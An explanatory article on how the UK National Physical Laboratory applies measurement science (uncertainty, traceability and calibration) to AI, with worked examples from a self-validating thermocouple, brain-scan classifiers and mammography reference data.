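# The UK National Physical Laboratory on AI Metrology and Trustworthy AI

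## What NPL is and why it says AI needs measurement science

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the United Kingdom's national metrology institute (NMI), which maintains the country's measurement standards. Metrology is the science of measurement. NPL was founded in 1900 and has its headquarters in Teddington, south-west London. *An introduction to NPL*, a 2024 set of slides by Sundeep Bhandari, explains that it is a public corporation belonging to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In May 2025 it had more than 1,400 staff and five regional laboratories besides Teddington, according to the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee's *Celebrating 125 years of impact and innovation* (2025).

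Most organisations that depend on NPL do so indirectly. About 4,500 businesses use it directly each year, and a further 74,000 rely on accredited calibration laboratories, which check their own equipment against standards held at NPL and its sister laboratories. NPL's work ranges from running the UK's National Timing Centre to building a standard for measuring the dose in proton radiotherapy.

Other countries have their own institutes, such as Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. They compare their standards under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty that now has 64 member states, so that a kilogram in one country matches a kilogram in another. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), at Sèvres near Paris, coordinates the system.

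NPL argues that the practices that make measurements of mass trustworthy should also apply to artificial intelligence.

### Measurement terms on a shop scale

A customer puts a bag of apples on a shop scale and pays according to the display. The mass of the apples is the measurand, the quantity that the measurement is meant to determine. The customer has reason to trust the displayed number because of a chain of comparisons, which Lancashire County Council has described. Its inspectors test shop scales with working weights. They compare these weights with more accurate local standards once a year, and compare the local standards with national secondary standards in Teddington every five years.

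The international prototype of the kilogram, a block of platinum-iridium in a French vault, used to be at the top of the council's chain. Since a revision agreed in 2018, all seven base units of the International System of Units (SI) have been defined by constants of nature. The cover of NPL's guide to measuring mass shows Kilogram 18, the UK's copy of the prototype, and a Kibble balance, which realises the unit of mass without a reference block by weighing an object against an electromagnetic force.

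A result is traceable when an unbroken chain like this links it to a reference standard, with every calibration documented and an uncertainty stated at each step. Calibration here means comparing an instrument's readings with known reference values. Even an excellent scale gives an untraceable result if a calibration certificate is missing.

Metrologists take their terms and their arithmetic from two documents. The *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), or VIM, defines the terms. It comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members are BIPM, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and six other bodies. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, standardises how to calculate and report uncertainty. It defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that describes "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably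 be attributed to the measurand". The word "reasonably" matters because the apples have only one mass, and the uncertainty describes how well the person weighing them knows it. For a metrologist, a result without an uncertainty is incomplete.

The calculation starts from a measurement model, the relation that gives the measurand Y from its inputs:

Y = f(X₁, …, X_N)

For the scale, the model can be as plain as m = R − E, where R is the reading and E is the error that the inspector found when testing the scale with a known weight. Suppose the display shows 1,004 g and the scale reads 2 g too high. The best estimate is then 1,002 g. Suppose also that the reading has a standard uncertainty u(R) of 0.8 g, because the display rounds and repeated weighings scatter, and that the inspector's figure for the error has a standard uncertainty u(E) of 0.6 g. The GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty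 multiplies each input's uncertainty by the sensitivity of the result to that input, then adds the squares. For independent inputs:

u²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ)

Both sensitivities have size 1, so u(m) = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 g. Doubling this gives the interval 1,002 g ± 2 g, which has roughly a 95% probability of containing the true mass if the errors follow a bell curve. The formula treats f as a straight line over the relevant range. Where this is inaccurate, a supplement to the GUM recommends a Monte Carlo calculation, which draws the inputs at random many times, puts each draw through the model and examines the spread of the results.

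The scatter between weighings reflects repeatability, which is how closely results agree when the same person weighs the same bag on the same scale within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when conditions change, such as the shop, the scale or the person weighing. A scale that gives the same wrong answer every time has good repeatability but can have poor reproducibility.

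Now suppose the shop replaces the scale with a camera and a neural network, a machine-learning model that estimates the weight of fruit from a photograph. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, by four NPL researchers (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), treats a trained network like this as a measurement model in its own right. Its f is fitted by an algorithm to training data rather than derived from physics. Here, the training data are photographs of fruit paired with weights from a calibrated scale. Because that scale has a certificate, traceability can extend into the training data. But the network's parameters generally have no physical interpretation, unlike the terms in m = R − E, where E is the scale's error.

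The GUM's usual procedure assumes that the model is known. A trained network breaks the assumption, and two sources of uncertainty then need separate treatment. A blurred photograph, or a hand covering part of the bag, creates uncertainty in the input data. Uncertainty in the model comes from what the training did not settle. A network that has seen only apples and pears will still return a weight for a melon, and a perfectly sharp photograph of the melon does nothing to make that weight reliable. Adel and colleagues use the machine-learning terms: aleatoric for uncertainty in the input data, epistemic for uncertainty in the model. (The fit is loose. Elsewhere in the same chapter aleatoric uncertainty means randomness intrinsic to the problem, and an input can also be uncertain because somebody calibrated a sensor badly.)

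A better camera reduces the input uncertainty, and adding photographs of melons to the training set reduces the model uncertainty. An analyst who propagates only the input uncertainty through a fixed network, as one would through m = R − E, omits the model uncertainty and reports an interval that is too narrow. Adel and colleagues think model uncertainty is often larger for machine learning than for physics-based models, so the omission may be serious.

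To test the camera, an inspector needs reference data as well as brass weights. Reference data is a dataset of documented quality and origin, in this case photographs of properly weighed fruit that were not used to train the network. An inspector can use the same photographs to test two manufacturers' cameras.

If the camera also named the fruit, its output would be a nominal property, a category with no size or order. Many AI outputs are nominal properties, including diagnoses and image labels, and they fit awkwardly into metrology, which developed around quantities. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), a draft of the fourth edition, extends its scope to the examination of nominal properties, on the grounds that transparent processes and reliable results characterise metrology better than numbers do. The new edition was still a draft when a ballot on it opened in April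 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*.

### The argument for applying metrology to AI

NPL set out its case in a position paper on its website, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The page is undated, but the paper probably dates from 2025. Paul Duncan of NPL published a shorter version as a blog post, *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, ahead of a summit on 17 and 18 March 2025, and promised the position paper "in the near future". The paper also gives NPL's founding date as 1900 and refers to 125 years of service to societies and economies.

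The argument is that as automated decisions need less and less human intervention, somebody has to assess the quality of the systems that make them. Users cannot do this unaided, because they cannot see how an AI system reaches its results or find out where its data came from and how that data was handled. A shop that bought the fruit camera, for example, could not tell why the camera returned 740 g or who weighed the fruit in the training photographs.

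NPL argues that national metrology institutes already specialise in tracing measurement information from a primary standard to its point of use. It infers that the same can be done along the life cycle of an AI system, so that developers and users can quantify their confidence in the system's data and algorithms. NPL's whole case depends on this inference, but the position paper gives it only one sentence.

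The inference is much stronger for data than for algorithms. Metrologists already do something close to recording which instrument produced a training example, when it was last calibrated and who labelled it. But even a complete record would not make the network's workings any clearer. Adel and colleagues try to address this by treating explanation as part of traceability. In their account, explainable AI aims to supply reference standards that make a system's decisions understandable. But an explanation has no certified value or stated uncertainty, so "standard" means something different here from what it means in metrology.

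A better reply comes from ordinary metrology. Shopkeepers trust a scale without understanding its load sensor because an inspector has tested it against known weights. An opaque network could likewise be trusted if it performed well against good references. The difficulty is then identifying those references, which is easy for weight but hard for a property such as fairness.

NPL's own strategists leave open whether assuring AI will require new approaches to traceability. *The Future of Metrology* (Brown, Bunch et al., 2025) lists this among the field's recurring questions. It also describes a form of traceability that does not end in an SI unit. For some critical technologies, including quantum devices and advanced materials, laboratories trace their results to an agreed written standard that sets out performance criteria and assessment methods. Laboratories could trace AI test results to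 an agreed test procedure in the same way. This would make their results comparable, but the procedure might still test the wrong thing. The paper says of indirect and proxy measurements in general that written standards provide stability and comparability, but metrologists must still find out how well the proxy represents the property of interest.

Louise Wright of NPL has described more concretely what carries over from metrology to AI. She chaired an international task group on trustworthy AI, and BIPM's *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* (2026) reports her remarks at a forum on metrology and digitalisation. Metrologists, she said, create confidence by carefully defining what they measure, by calibration and traceability, and by evaluating uncertainty. For AI this would mean traceable training and test data, tests that address clearly defined risks, and outputs with a suitable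 uncertainty. The clearly defined risk takes the place of the measurand, the quantity to be measured, and this may be the most useful of the parallels she draws. For the camera, "safe to use" has to be replaced by something measurable, such as how often it overcharges by more than 5 g on the fruit this shop sells.

The rest of the position paper's argument concerns institutions. NMIs are government bodies or work at arm's length from government, so they can test competing companies' products without a commercial stake in the result. They also belong to an international network, through BIPM and the European association EURAMET, which can help to spread common methods across borders alongside standards bodies such as ISO. These advantages matter because developers supply much of the evidence about their own systems, but any impartial public laboratory with good foreign contacts would have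 them too. Expertise in traceability and uncertainty is what distinguishes a metrology institute, so the institutional argument depends on the earlier inference that this expertise transfers to AI.

Stacie Hoffmann, who heads NPL's data science and AI department, writes in her March 2026 article *Getting the Measure of AI* that metrology laid the foundations for safe aviation and pharmaceuticals and now has a central role in making AI safe. These precedents are good evidence that new technologies benefit from shared measurements, but weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the strength of an alloy and the dose of a drug were physical quantities with units before anyone regulated them.

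NPL has a stake in this argument because it is proposing a role for institutes like itself, and the same position paper announces plans for an on-demand service to provide confidence in aspects of AI systems. The paper also sets limits on that role. It contains no trial in which metrological methods found a fault that other testing had missed, so it is best read as a programme of work.

The programme has four main tasks:

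- **Uncertainty.** NPL wants AI predictions and decisions to come with a reliable quantitative statement of uncertainty, and proposes that NMIs develop the techniques and worked examples. This is the closest to what the institutes already do, although the model uncertainty of a trained network takes them beyond the GUM's usual procedure.
- **Data quality.** NMIs would provide ways to assess the quality and integrity of data throughout a system's life. NPL concedes that ensuring high-quality, unbiased training data for every system is difficult, and makes the more modest point that knowing the quality of the data helps people to understand a system's limitations.
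- **Bias.** Testing and validation would help to find biases in data and in measurement processes, including the calibration of instruments.
- **Standard datasets.** NMIs would build benchmark datasets from calibrated measurements, against which companies could test their systems. Duncan's blog post offered "standards and techniques" for judging data quality; by the time of the position paper the offer had become "standard data sets and techniques".

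The task on bias conflates two meanings of the word. To a metrologist, bias is a systematic error, such as a shop scale that is always off by 2 g. In discussions of AI, it usually means unfair outcomes for some group of people. The meanings overlap when a medical sensor reads consistently high for one group of patients, and a calibration laboratory can help directly with that problem. But a hiring model that learns from a company's past decisions can produce unfair outcomes even if every entry in those records is accurate and no instrument is at fault.

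NPL expects the most interest from regulated and safety-critical sectors such as healthcare, aerospace and pharmaceutical manufacturing, where firms already have to document the quality of their data. It plans to take its first examples from medicine and manufacturing.

### AI for measurement and measurement for AI

The fruit camera required two kinds of work, and NPL does both. One was building a measuring device with a neural network inside it, which is an example of AI for measurement, the use of AI as part of a measuring process. The other was testing whether the network could be trusted. NPL calls this measurement for AI, and it covers applying measurement science to any AI system, whatever the system does.

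In his 2024 slides, Bhandari, NPL's chief digital innovation officer, distinguished between metrologists using AI and metrologists offering their methods to everyone else. One challenge he listed was to use machine learning in a principled, explainable and transparent way to draw trusted information about physical, chemical, biological and environmental systems from measured data, and to help metrologists do this without compromising their established principles. The other was to find out how traceability, uncertainty and calibration could inform standards, regulation and policy, to bring trust "more generally to systems that use AI".

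The same division appears on NPL's web page on trustworthy AI. Most of the page covers tools for keeping measurement information traceable as it passes through AI systems, with work on data provenance, uncertainty, interpretability, software quality and evaluation metrics. A separate paragraph describes efforts to use machine learning in measurement science and gives the example of a thermocouple that recalibrates itself.

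NPL also calls measurement for AI "metrology for AI". In October 2025 it held an invitation-only meeting on the subject at Bushy House, its historic building in Teddington, in a series that revives its symposia of 1953 to 1963. The announcement, on NPL's *Bushy House Scientific meetings* page, used the term to mean the role that metrology, metrics and benchmarks can play in AI assurance. AI assurance is the work of testing, evaluating and documenting a system so that others can judge whether its risks are acceptable. The meeting's questions included how to measure the trustworthiness of AI or the quality of training data, and which measurement standards need to be, or can be, developed.

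The phrase "AI for metrology and metrology for AI" comes from the title of a workshop at BIPM on 11 March 2026. According to the programme, BIPM's *AI in a metrological context* (2026), NPL's Wright chaired the session on AI for metrology, and NPL's Duncan chaired one on AI safety, metrics and the role of NMIs. The closing discussion was about whether the future role of AI at the institutes was to "assist or assess". The international task group that Wright had chaired also covers both the use of AI for metrology and metrological services for assessing AI, according to its terms of reference in BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI*.

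NPL's papers do not always separate the two lines of work. The position paper is almost entirely about confidence in AI systems at large, but it ends by promising that NPL will lead "the integration of AI within metrology", which is the other line. Conversely, the chapter by Adel and colleagues presents its subject as trustworthy AI in metrology and concentrates on networks that serve as measurement models, but then turns to good practice in preparing images for ship navigation systems that detect and classify vessels.

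Some of this overlap is in the work itself. BioAirMet, a European project in which NPL takes part, fits both descriptions. It concerns the automatic monitoring of pollen and fungal spores. The monitor uses machine learning to take a measurement, and NPL contributes guidance on quantifying the accuracy and uncertainty of the algorithms. NPL also makes the connection deliberately. Its *Data Science and AI* page presents the tools for trustworthy AI as the way NPL incorporates AI into measurement science.

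The two lines still differ in what would count as success. When a network estimates a temperature, the answer has a unit, and a laboratory can compare it with a temperature known by other means. When a laboratory measures a property of the AI system itself, such as robustness or fairness, somebody must first define that property for a particular use and then find or build something to compare it with. Good results with AI inside instruments are therefore evidence that NPL can handle machine learning carefully, but they do not by themselves support the broader claim that metrology can make AI systems in general trustworthy.

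## Machine learning inside a measuring instrument

NPL's best-developed example of AI for measurement is a thermocouple for measuring temperature in furnaces. A thermocouple consists of two wires of different metals joined at the tip. Heating the tip produces a small voltage, which a calibration converts into a temperature.

At high temperatures a thermocouple's wires slowly change, so the same voltage corresponds to a different temperature. Metrologists call this calibration drift. Pearce, Veltcheva and colleagues, in *Progress towards in-situ traceability and digitalization of temperature measurements* (2023), describe it as "insidious" because nothing in the process indicates that it is happening. Drift is costly where tolerances are narrow. Manufacturers heat-treat turbine blades at more than 1300 °C, where recalibrating a sensor is extremely difficult. According to EURAMET's *Industrial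 self-validating thermocouples*, they frequently replace the sensors instead, and lose production time each time.

### How the thermocouple corrects itself

NPL's solution is to build a reference temperature into the sensor. *Integrated self-validating thermocouples with a reference temperature up to 1329 °C* (Tucker, Andreu and colleagues, 2018) describes the construction. A graphite cell 4 mm wide, holding about 0.3 g of metal, sits against the tip of the thermocouple. The cell and wires fit inside a ceramic sheath of the standard 7 mm diameter, so a factory can replace an ordinary thermocouple with this device. The metal may be silver, gold, copper or an alloy with carbon, depending on the process temperature. NPL has licensed the design to the British manufacturer CCPI Europe, under the trade name INSEVA.

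As the furnace heats up through the metal's melting point, the ingot absorbs heat by melting instead of getting hotter. The thermocouple's reading levels off, typically for a few minutes, and rises again when all the metal is liquid. The difference between the known melting point and the reading on this plateau gives the correction:

C = T − R

Here T is the melting point and R is the plateau reading. Copper melts at 1084.62 °C; the other numbers in this example are invented. If the plateau reading is 1081.92 °C, the correction is 1084.62 − 1081.92 = +2.70 °C. Suppose the standard uncertainty is 0.3 °C for the ingot's melting point and 0.4 °C for the plateau reading, and the two are independent. The combined standard uncertainty is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 °C. Doubling this, as for the shop scale, gives a correction of 2.7 °C ± 1.0 °C. The thermocouple has almost certainly drifted, and the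 operator should add 2.7 °C to readings near copper's melting point. Using the same correction at 700 °C would require an assumption about how drift varies with temperature.

The ingot could drift too, mainly through contamination, but one part per million of impurity shifts the melting point by only about 0.001 °C. Pearce and colleagues had found no measurable drift in the ingots, even in aerospace heat treatment.

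A more serious problem is that the tip touches the outside of the cell and is not immersed in the metal, so its temperature during melting is between the ingot's and the furnace's. Tucker and colleagues found that for each extra degree between furnace and ingot, the plateau reading rose by about 0.23 °C in a copper device and 0.06 °C in a nickel-carbon one. In the example above, a furnace 5 °C hotter would raise the plateau reading by about 1.1 °C and reduce the correction to about 1.6 °C. An interval of ± 1.0 °C around that figure would not include the correct value.

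In *Optimizing miniature phase change cells for in-process self-validating thermocouples* (2025), Pearce, Tucker and colleagues simulated the heat flow. They expect the furnace to have the least influence at the start of melting, when its temperature is still close to the ingot's. A good correction therefore depends on finding when melting starts, and NPL has tried to automate this step.

### What machine learning replaced

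Until recently, a person found the onset by looking at a graph. As Bilson, Thompson and colleagues explain in *A Machine Learning Approach to Automation and Uncertainty Evaluation for Self-Validating Thermocouples* (2024), the person had to zoom in on the readings around the melting temperature, and the procedure could depend on the shape of the plateau. Software already helped in the 2018 experiments by fitting a cubic curve to the readings around the plateau, but such a fit is useful only once the plateau has been found.

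That is harder in industry than in a laboratory. Tucker and colleagues tested one copper device in a ceramics furnace in Romania and recorded 33 plateaus in under a year. In a gas-fired furnace at the University of Strathclyde, a second device produced only two reliable plateaus in about eight months. Burners switching on and off hid several others, and there were intermittent electrical faults.

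The Strathclyde trial also supports stating an uncertainty with every correction. The two plateau readings differed by up to 3.4 °C, but when NPL recalibrated the thermocouple afterwards, it had hardly drifted. If the full 3.4 °C is right, at least one of the readings was wrong by 1.7 °C or more. An automatic system that relied on that reading would have made the thermocouple less accurate.

The model that Bilson and colleagues developed recognises the shape of a plateau in the readings, then estimates where melting begins and gives an uncertainty for that estimate. According to Adel and colleagues, it has a few interpretable parameters that define the plateau's characteristics. These might include its height, its length and the sharpness of the bend at its start. An engineer can check such numbers against the graph and would know to reject a supposed plateau that lasted only two seconds.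 Adel and colleagues want the model's interpretability and stated uncertainty to make it acceptable in safety-critical settings. A small model also suits the task because a melting curve has a simple shape that physicists already understand.

The model's reported onset uncertainty contributes to the uncertainty of the plateau reading, for which the example assumed 0.4 °C. The onset is uncertain because several slightly different curves can fit the same noisy readings almost equally well, and each puts the onset in a slightly different place. Machin and Pearce call the current approach "machine-learning/Bayesian" in *NPL activity report to CCT 2024 to 2026*. A Bayesian method gives a probability distribution over the possible curves, so noisier readings generally widen the distribution and increase the stated uncertainty.

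On test data from CCPI Europe, Bilson and colleagues' model detected plateaus with 100% accuracy. Its predictions of calibration drift had a cross-validated R² of 0.99, so they accounted for 99% of the variance in drift in data held back from training. The typical error was therefore about a tenth of the standard deviation of the drifts. If that standard deviation were 3 °C, for example, the typical error would be 0.3 °C.

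R² has no unit, so a furnace operator cannot use it to judge how far to trust a particular correction. Pearce and colleagues had reported in 2023 that, on data outside the training set, NPL's algorithm determined the melting point with an expanded uncertainty of roughly 0.5 °C for gold and 1.0 °C for silver, at about 95% coverage.

They thought a better algorithm was unlikely to reduce these figures, because the physical set-up accounts for most of the uncertainty. The 2018 results support this view. Tucker and colleagues listed every source of uncertainty for a nickel-carbon device and arrived at an expanded uncertainty of 1.95 °C. EURAMET's figure of less than 1 °C above 1300 °C matches this only if it refers to the standard uncertainty, which is doubled to give the expanded one. Locating the plateau contributed about 0.2% of the total variance. The temperature difference between furnace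 and ingot contributed about half, and scatter between repeated measurements contributed most of the rest.

Machine learning therefore saves labour here but does little to improve precision. Its value will depend on whether it can find plateaus in difficult conditions such as those at Strathclyde. This remains uncertain because the perfect detection score was achieved on data from a single supplier. Pearce and colleagues asked for tests on more diverse data to demonstrate an "all weather" capability.

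Those tests are still going on. Tucker, Pearce and colleagues tested five devices during real heat treatments in a vacuum furnace. Their paper, *In-situ traceability to the ITS-90 using integrated self-validating thermocouples*, also discusses what full automation would still require. In 2026 Machin and Pearce reported that industrial trials were under way and that automatic plateau detection was still in development. A European project described in *Thermometry with embedded SI traceability for industrial applications* (2025) includes further work on AI for this kind of thermometry and runs until late 2027.

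### A trained model as a measurement model

In the thermocouple, machine learning only helps to supply R, and the subtraction C = T − R comes from physics. In other instruments, such as the fruit camera, a trained model replaces the whole measurement model.

Adel and colleagues describe two stages. First, an algorithm searches a family of functions for a function f that fits many known values of Y and their inputs, so that Y ≈ f(X₁, …, X_N). Then a user feeds new inputs into f to estimate Y and its uncertainty.

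Metrologists build machine learning into a measuring instrument when the physics is too complicated to write down. NPL uses underwater microphones to find out how human activity changes sound levels in the ocean. For many such problems, no theory is good enough to calculate the answer. Satellite instruments that observe the same vegetation or ozone often disagree for reasons nobody fully understands, so researchers train models to correct one instrument against another.

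Using machine learning in an instrument usually means losing physical meaning, as with the fruit camera. The thermocouple's plateau model is an exception because its few parameters are interpretable. Adel and colleagues put an average-sized neural network at half a billion parameters. Evidence that NPL can state the plateau model's uncertainty well does not automatically apply to a network of that size.

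### What an uncertainty evaluation has to cover

Adel and colleagues set out seven requirements for evaluating uncertainty in regression, the kind of machine learning that predicts a number. The list comes from an earlier NPL report, *Uncertainty evaluation for machine learning* (2021), by Thompson, Jagan and colleagues, who compiled it after experimenting with three methods. Gaussian processes directly produce a probability distribution, which usually widens far from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and deep ensembles train several networks separately. Both use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

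Two of the requirements concern the model itself, because an uncertainty calculated from a bad model cannot be relied on. The model must be flexible enough to capture the real relationship between inputs and output. A model that ignored the furnace's influence on the plateau could give the same wrong onset every time, with a small uncertainty. The GUM similarly requires metrologists to correct for every significant systematic effect they recognise before stating an uncertainty. The model must also generalise beyond its training data. A plateau detector that had learned the peculiarities of one furnace would fail in another.

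Three more requirements concern what the uncertainty has to include:

- Random effects, such as electrical noise in the readings.
- Insufficient data. A detector trained only on electric furnaces should report a larger uncertainty when it meets the fluctuations of a gas burner.
- Propagation of the inputs' uncertainty. Many machine-learning methods treat the inputs as exact, but in metrology they are often instrument readings with uncertainties of their own.

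A standard identity in probability theory shows how this uncertainty and the model's own add up. If θ stands for the model's parameters, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term is the variance that remains for a given set of parameters, averaged over all plausible sets, and it includes the effect of uncertain inputs. The second term measures how much the predictions of plausible models differ. Passing uncertain inputs through one fixed network estimates only the first term. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for optical pulse signals, adds the choice of model type as a source of uncertainty. For example, a cubic curve and some other shape may both fit a melting plateau well but give different starting points for it.

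The last two requirements are that a method should be principled, keeping to metrology's precise definition of uncertainty, and that it should scale to large models. These are hard to meet together, because exact calculations require too much computation for large networks, and methods that require less sacrifice some of the principles. Recent NPL research has produced exact results for some models. *Analytical results for combined data and model uncertainty for machine learning regression* (Thompson, 2025) derives formulas covering both kinds of uncertainty for some popular models, including linear regression and Gaussian processes. For neural networks, *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact results for networks with a single hidden layer, and only for propagation through a fixed model. Thompson and McCrory point out that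 a tester without access to a model's inner workings can do no more than propagate uncertainty through it in this way.

### Why traceability is easiest here

Traceability is much easier here than in most uses of AI because the thermocouple's output is a temperature. A laboratory calibrates the ingot's melting point before the device goes into service. That calibration links to the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which assigns agreed temperatures to the melting or freezing of pure metals, and through it to the kelvin. The machine-learning model adds a step to this chain, between the ingot and the corrected reading, and has its own uncertainty.

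After both copper trials, NPL also checked the thermocouples independently by testing them in a full-sized copper cell in its laboratory. That test involves no machine learning, so the comparison could reveal whether an algorithm had been supplying bad corrections and how large the error was in degrees. Another laboratory could repeat the test with its own copper.

A laboratory cell cannot reproduce all the conditions in a working furnace. The copper test at NPL showed that the Strathclyde thermocouple had not drifted, but it could not recover the plateaus that the gas burners had hidden. NPL and CCPI Europe need melting curves from many more furnaces to find out how often an algorithm misses a plateau or reports a false one.

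## Testing a classifier and stating its uncertainty

NPL could check its thermocouple against melting copper because the output was a temperature. A classifier, an AI model that assigns its input to one of several categories, rarely has such a convenient reference. NPL's guide *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, Report MS 62) explains how to test one. Its example is a classifier that labels patients from MRI brain scans as healthy, mildly cognitively impaired or having Alzheimer's disease.

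The guide covers more than accuracy. NPL uses "trustworthiness" to mean the set of properties that justify relying on an AI system for a given purpose. A 2024 chapter by Adel and colleagues divides these properties into technical ones, such as reliability, robustness and security; socio-technical ones, such as explainability, privacy and freedom from bias; and social ones, such as transparency, accountability and fairness. These groups overlap. Bias and fairness are in different groups, for example, but the usual measures of bias are also measures of fairness.

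### From input data to test results

A tester first checks the format, type and range of every field in the dataset, including whether the brightness of each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is plausible, and looks for missing values, duplicates and outliers. The tester then counts the examples in each class. People seldom have a brain scan without a medical reason, so a dataset may contain far more patients than healthy people. Developers can compensate by repeating examples from the smaller class or dropping some from the larger one.

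These checks would not detect a scanner that made every image slightly too bright if the values stayed within range. Adel, McCrory and colleagues exclude data collection from their scope, although a metrology institute can contribute most there.

The next stage is training, where a tester asks whether the developer had enough data for the chosen model. A brain scan has about a million voxels, and a large network trained on only a moderate number of scans may memorise them instead of finding patterns that apply to new patients. A simpler model might be less accurate but easier to understand.

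In the test phase, the classifier labels scans that played no part in its training. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test scans come from people with Alzheimer's, and that the classifier reports the disease in 150 scans and is right about 80 of them. Treating the other two labels as one gives these results:

- **Precision**, the share of positive reports that are correct, is 80/150 = 53%.
- **Recall**, the share of actual cases that the classifier finds, is 80/100 = 80%.
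- **Accuracy**, the share of all scans with the correct label, is (80 + 830)/1,000 = 91%.

A useless classifier that never reported Alzheimer's would have an accuracy of 90%, so accuracy alone says little here.

Adel, McCrory and colleagues describe metrics like these as universally agreed. Two laboratories with the same labelled scans and classifier outputs would calculate the same figures. But they could still disagree about which figure matters most in a memory clinic, and the calculation treats the doctors' diagnoses as correct.

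### Properties that depend on the user

The last stage covers properties whose requirements depend on the application. Adel, McCrory and colleagues say these are harder to measure because researchers began studying them more recently and because the results depend on what the users already know. For example, one clinician may find an explanation of a diagnosis sound while another finds the same explanation unacceptable.

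For a brain scan, the explanation may be a map highlighting the voxels that most influenced the diagnosis. Adel, McCrory and colleagues suggest assessing how satisfied the recipient is with the explanation. To make the assessment more consistent, they suggest preferring simpler explanations, such as those that highlight few pixels. This is a weak substitute for a reference value, because a small highlighted area may be easy to understand and still misrepresent how the network reached its answer. A laboratory could measure how often clinicians agree about explanations, as a form of reproducibility, but they might agree on a misleading one.

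Adaptability is easier to measure. A tester can run the brain-scan classifier on scans of patients from another part of the world and measure how much its recall falls. Someone has to choose the second population, but the agreed metrics then apply.

Measures of bias also give a number once somebody has made a choice. Demographic parity requires a positive outcome at equal rates in each group:

P(positive | group A) = P(positive | group B)

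If a school's automated system admits 60% of boys and 45% of girls, it fails a test of equal admission rates by 15 percentage points. Disparate impact compares how much harm a model does to different groups, and Adel, McCrory and colleagues call it the most common measure of bias. Removing race or gender from the data does not prevent bias, because a network can often infer race from an address.

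Demographic parity suits admissions better than diagnosis. Alzheimer's is more common at 80 than at 60, so an accurate classifier should diagnose it at different rates in the two age groups. Disparate impact is more useful here if the harm is a missed diagnosis. A classifier with a recall of 85% for women and 70% for men would miss 15% of affected women and 30% of affected men.

MS 62 also recommends synthetic data for investigating bias, but its example shows the limits of this approach. In a bank's records, 56% of the customers who left were women. A generative model trained on those records produced artificial customers, and 57% of those who left were women. A model that imitates the records well would reproduce the imbalance whatever its cause, although Adel, McCrory and colleagues take the result as confirmation of the trend. They also note that checking the trend further would require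 real data from other banks or periods.

### Reference data for mammograms

MAIBAI, a European project, is working on better test data for AI that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. It plans to benchmark AI tools on a large database of real mammograms. INRiM, Italy's metrology institute, coordinates the project, and NPL is a partner. The project runs from 2023 to 2026 with €1.568 million from the EU, according to EURAMET's *Developing a metrological framework for assessment of image-based Artificial Intelligence systems*.

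A hospital could use good reference data to find out which kinds of image an AI system handles poorly, if the data included a record of how each image was made. In an NPL-led study, *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) identify features that such records should cover. Some describe the women imaged, such as age and ethnicity, and others describe the image, such as the brand of scanner, the exposure and the image processing. A tester could then report recall for each category as well as overall.

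Existing datasets often lack this information. *Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets* reviewed 254 datasets and found that only 28 were accessible and only 12% reported race or ethnicity.

A MAIBAI paper, *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen, 2025), shows how much the equipment varies. It collected settings from 497 systems in the UK. Each of the seven scanner models had between two and seven software versions in use, and even the seven Fujifilm machines had five different image-processing set-ups. The survey used images of a test object with breast-like structures, so it shows that images can differ but not how an AI system would respond to them.

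De Vries and colleagues (2023) found that a software upgrade to mammography equipment tripled the proportion of women whom a commercial AI system would have called back for further tests. Resetting the system's decision threshold, the score above which it flags an image, reduced that proportion from 47.7% to 13.0%.

*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers of breast density trained and validated on mammograms from 10,156 women. On its scoring scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on one manufacturer's images scored 0.97 or 0.98 on images from that manufacturer, but between 0.56 and 0.90 on other manufacturers' images. The densities treated as correct came from another program, Volpara, so the scores strictly measure agreement with Volpara.

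A classifier trained on a mixture of manufacturers did best overall. But Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, found that the harm from pooling datasets from different sources could outweigh the benefit of the extra cancer cases. If most of the cancers come from one dataset, for instance, a network can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease.

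Reference data for mammography will also go out of date, unlike the melting point of copper. Hickman and colleagues' images date from 2012 to 2015, and scanners have changed since. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) gives a similar warning about the older images that developers probably used for training, and calls for independent tests of how such changes affect AI systems.

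### Uncertainty for a category

A clinician also needs to know how uncertain a particular diagnosis is. A class label is a nominal property, so there is no distance between two labels from which to calculate a standard deviation. Under the third edition of the VIM, the term "measurement" does not apply to nominal properties, and neither the VIM nor the GUM defines how to express their uncertainty. The nearest precedent is a GUM document on conformity assessment, which covers, for example, the probability that a water sample's mercury content is within a legal limit. But that classification follows a fixed rule, so it has no uncertainty from training.

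*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a classifier should give a probability for every class. With K classes, the probabilities p₁, …, p_K must add up to 1 and form a probability mass function. This function describes uncertainty about a category, as a bell curve does for a mass or temperature.

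Five sources of uncertainty should contribute to these probabilities. For the brain scans, they are:

- errors in the training scans or their labels
- patients with different conditions whose scans look alike
- the choice of model type
- the values of the model's fitted parameters
- noise in the new patient's scan

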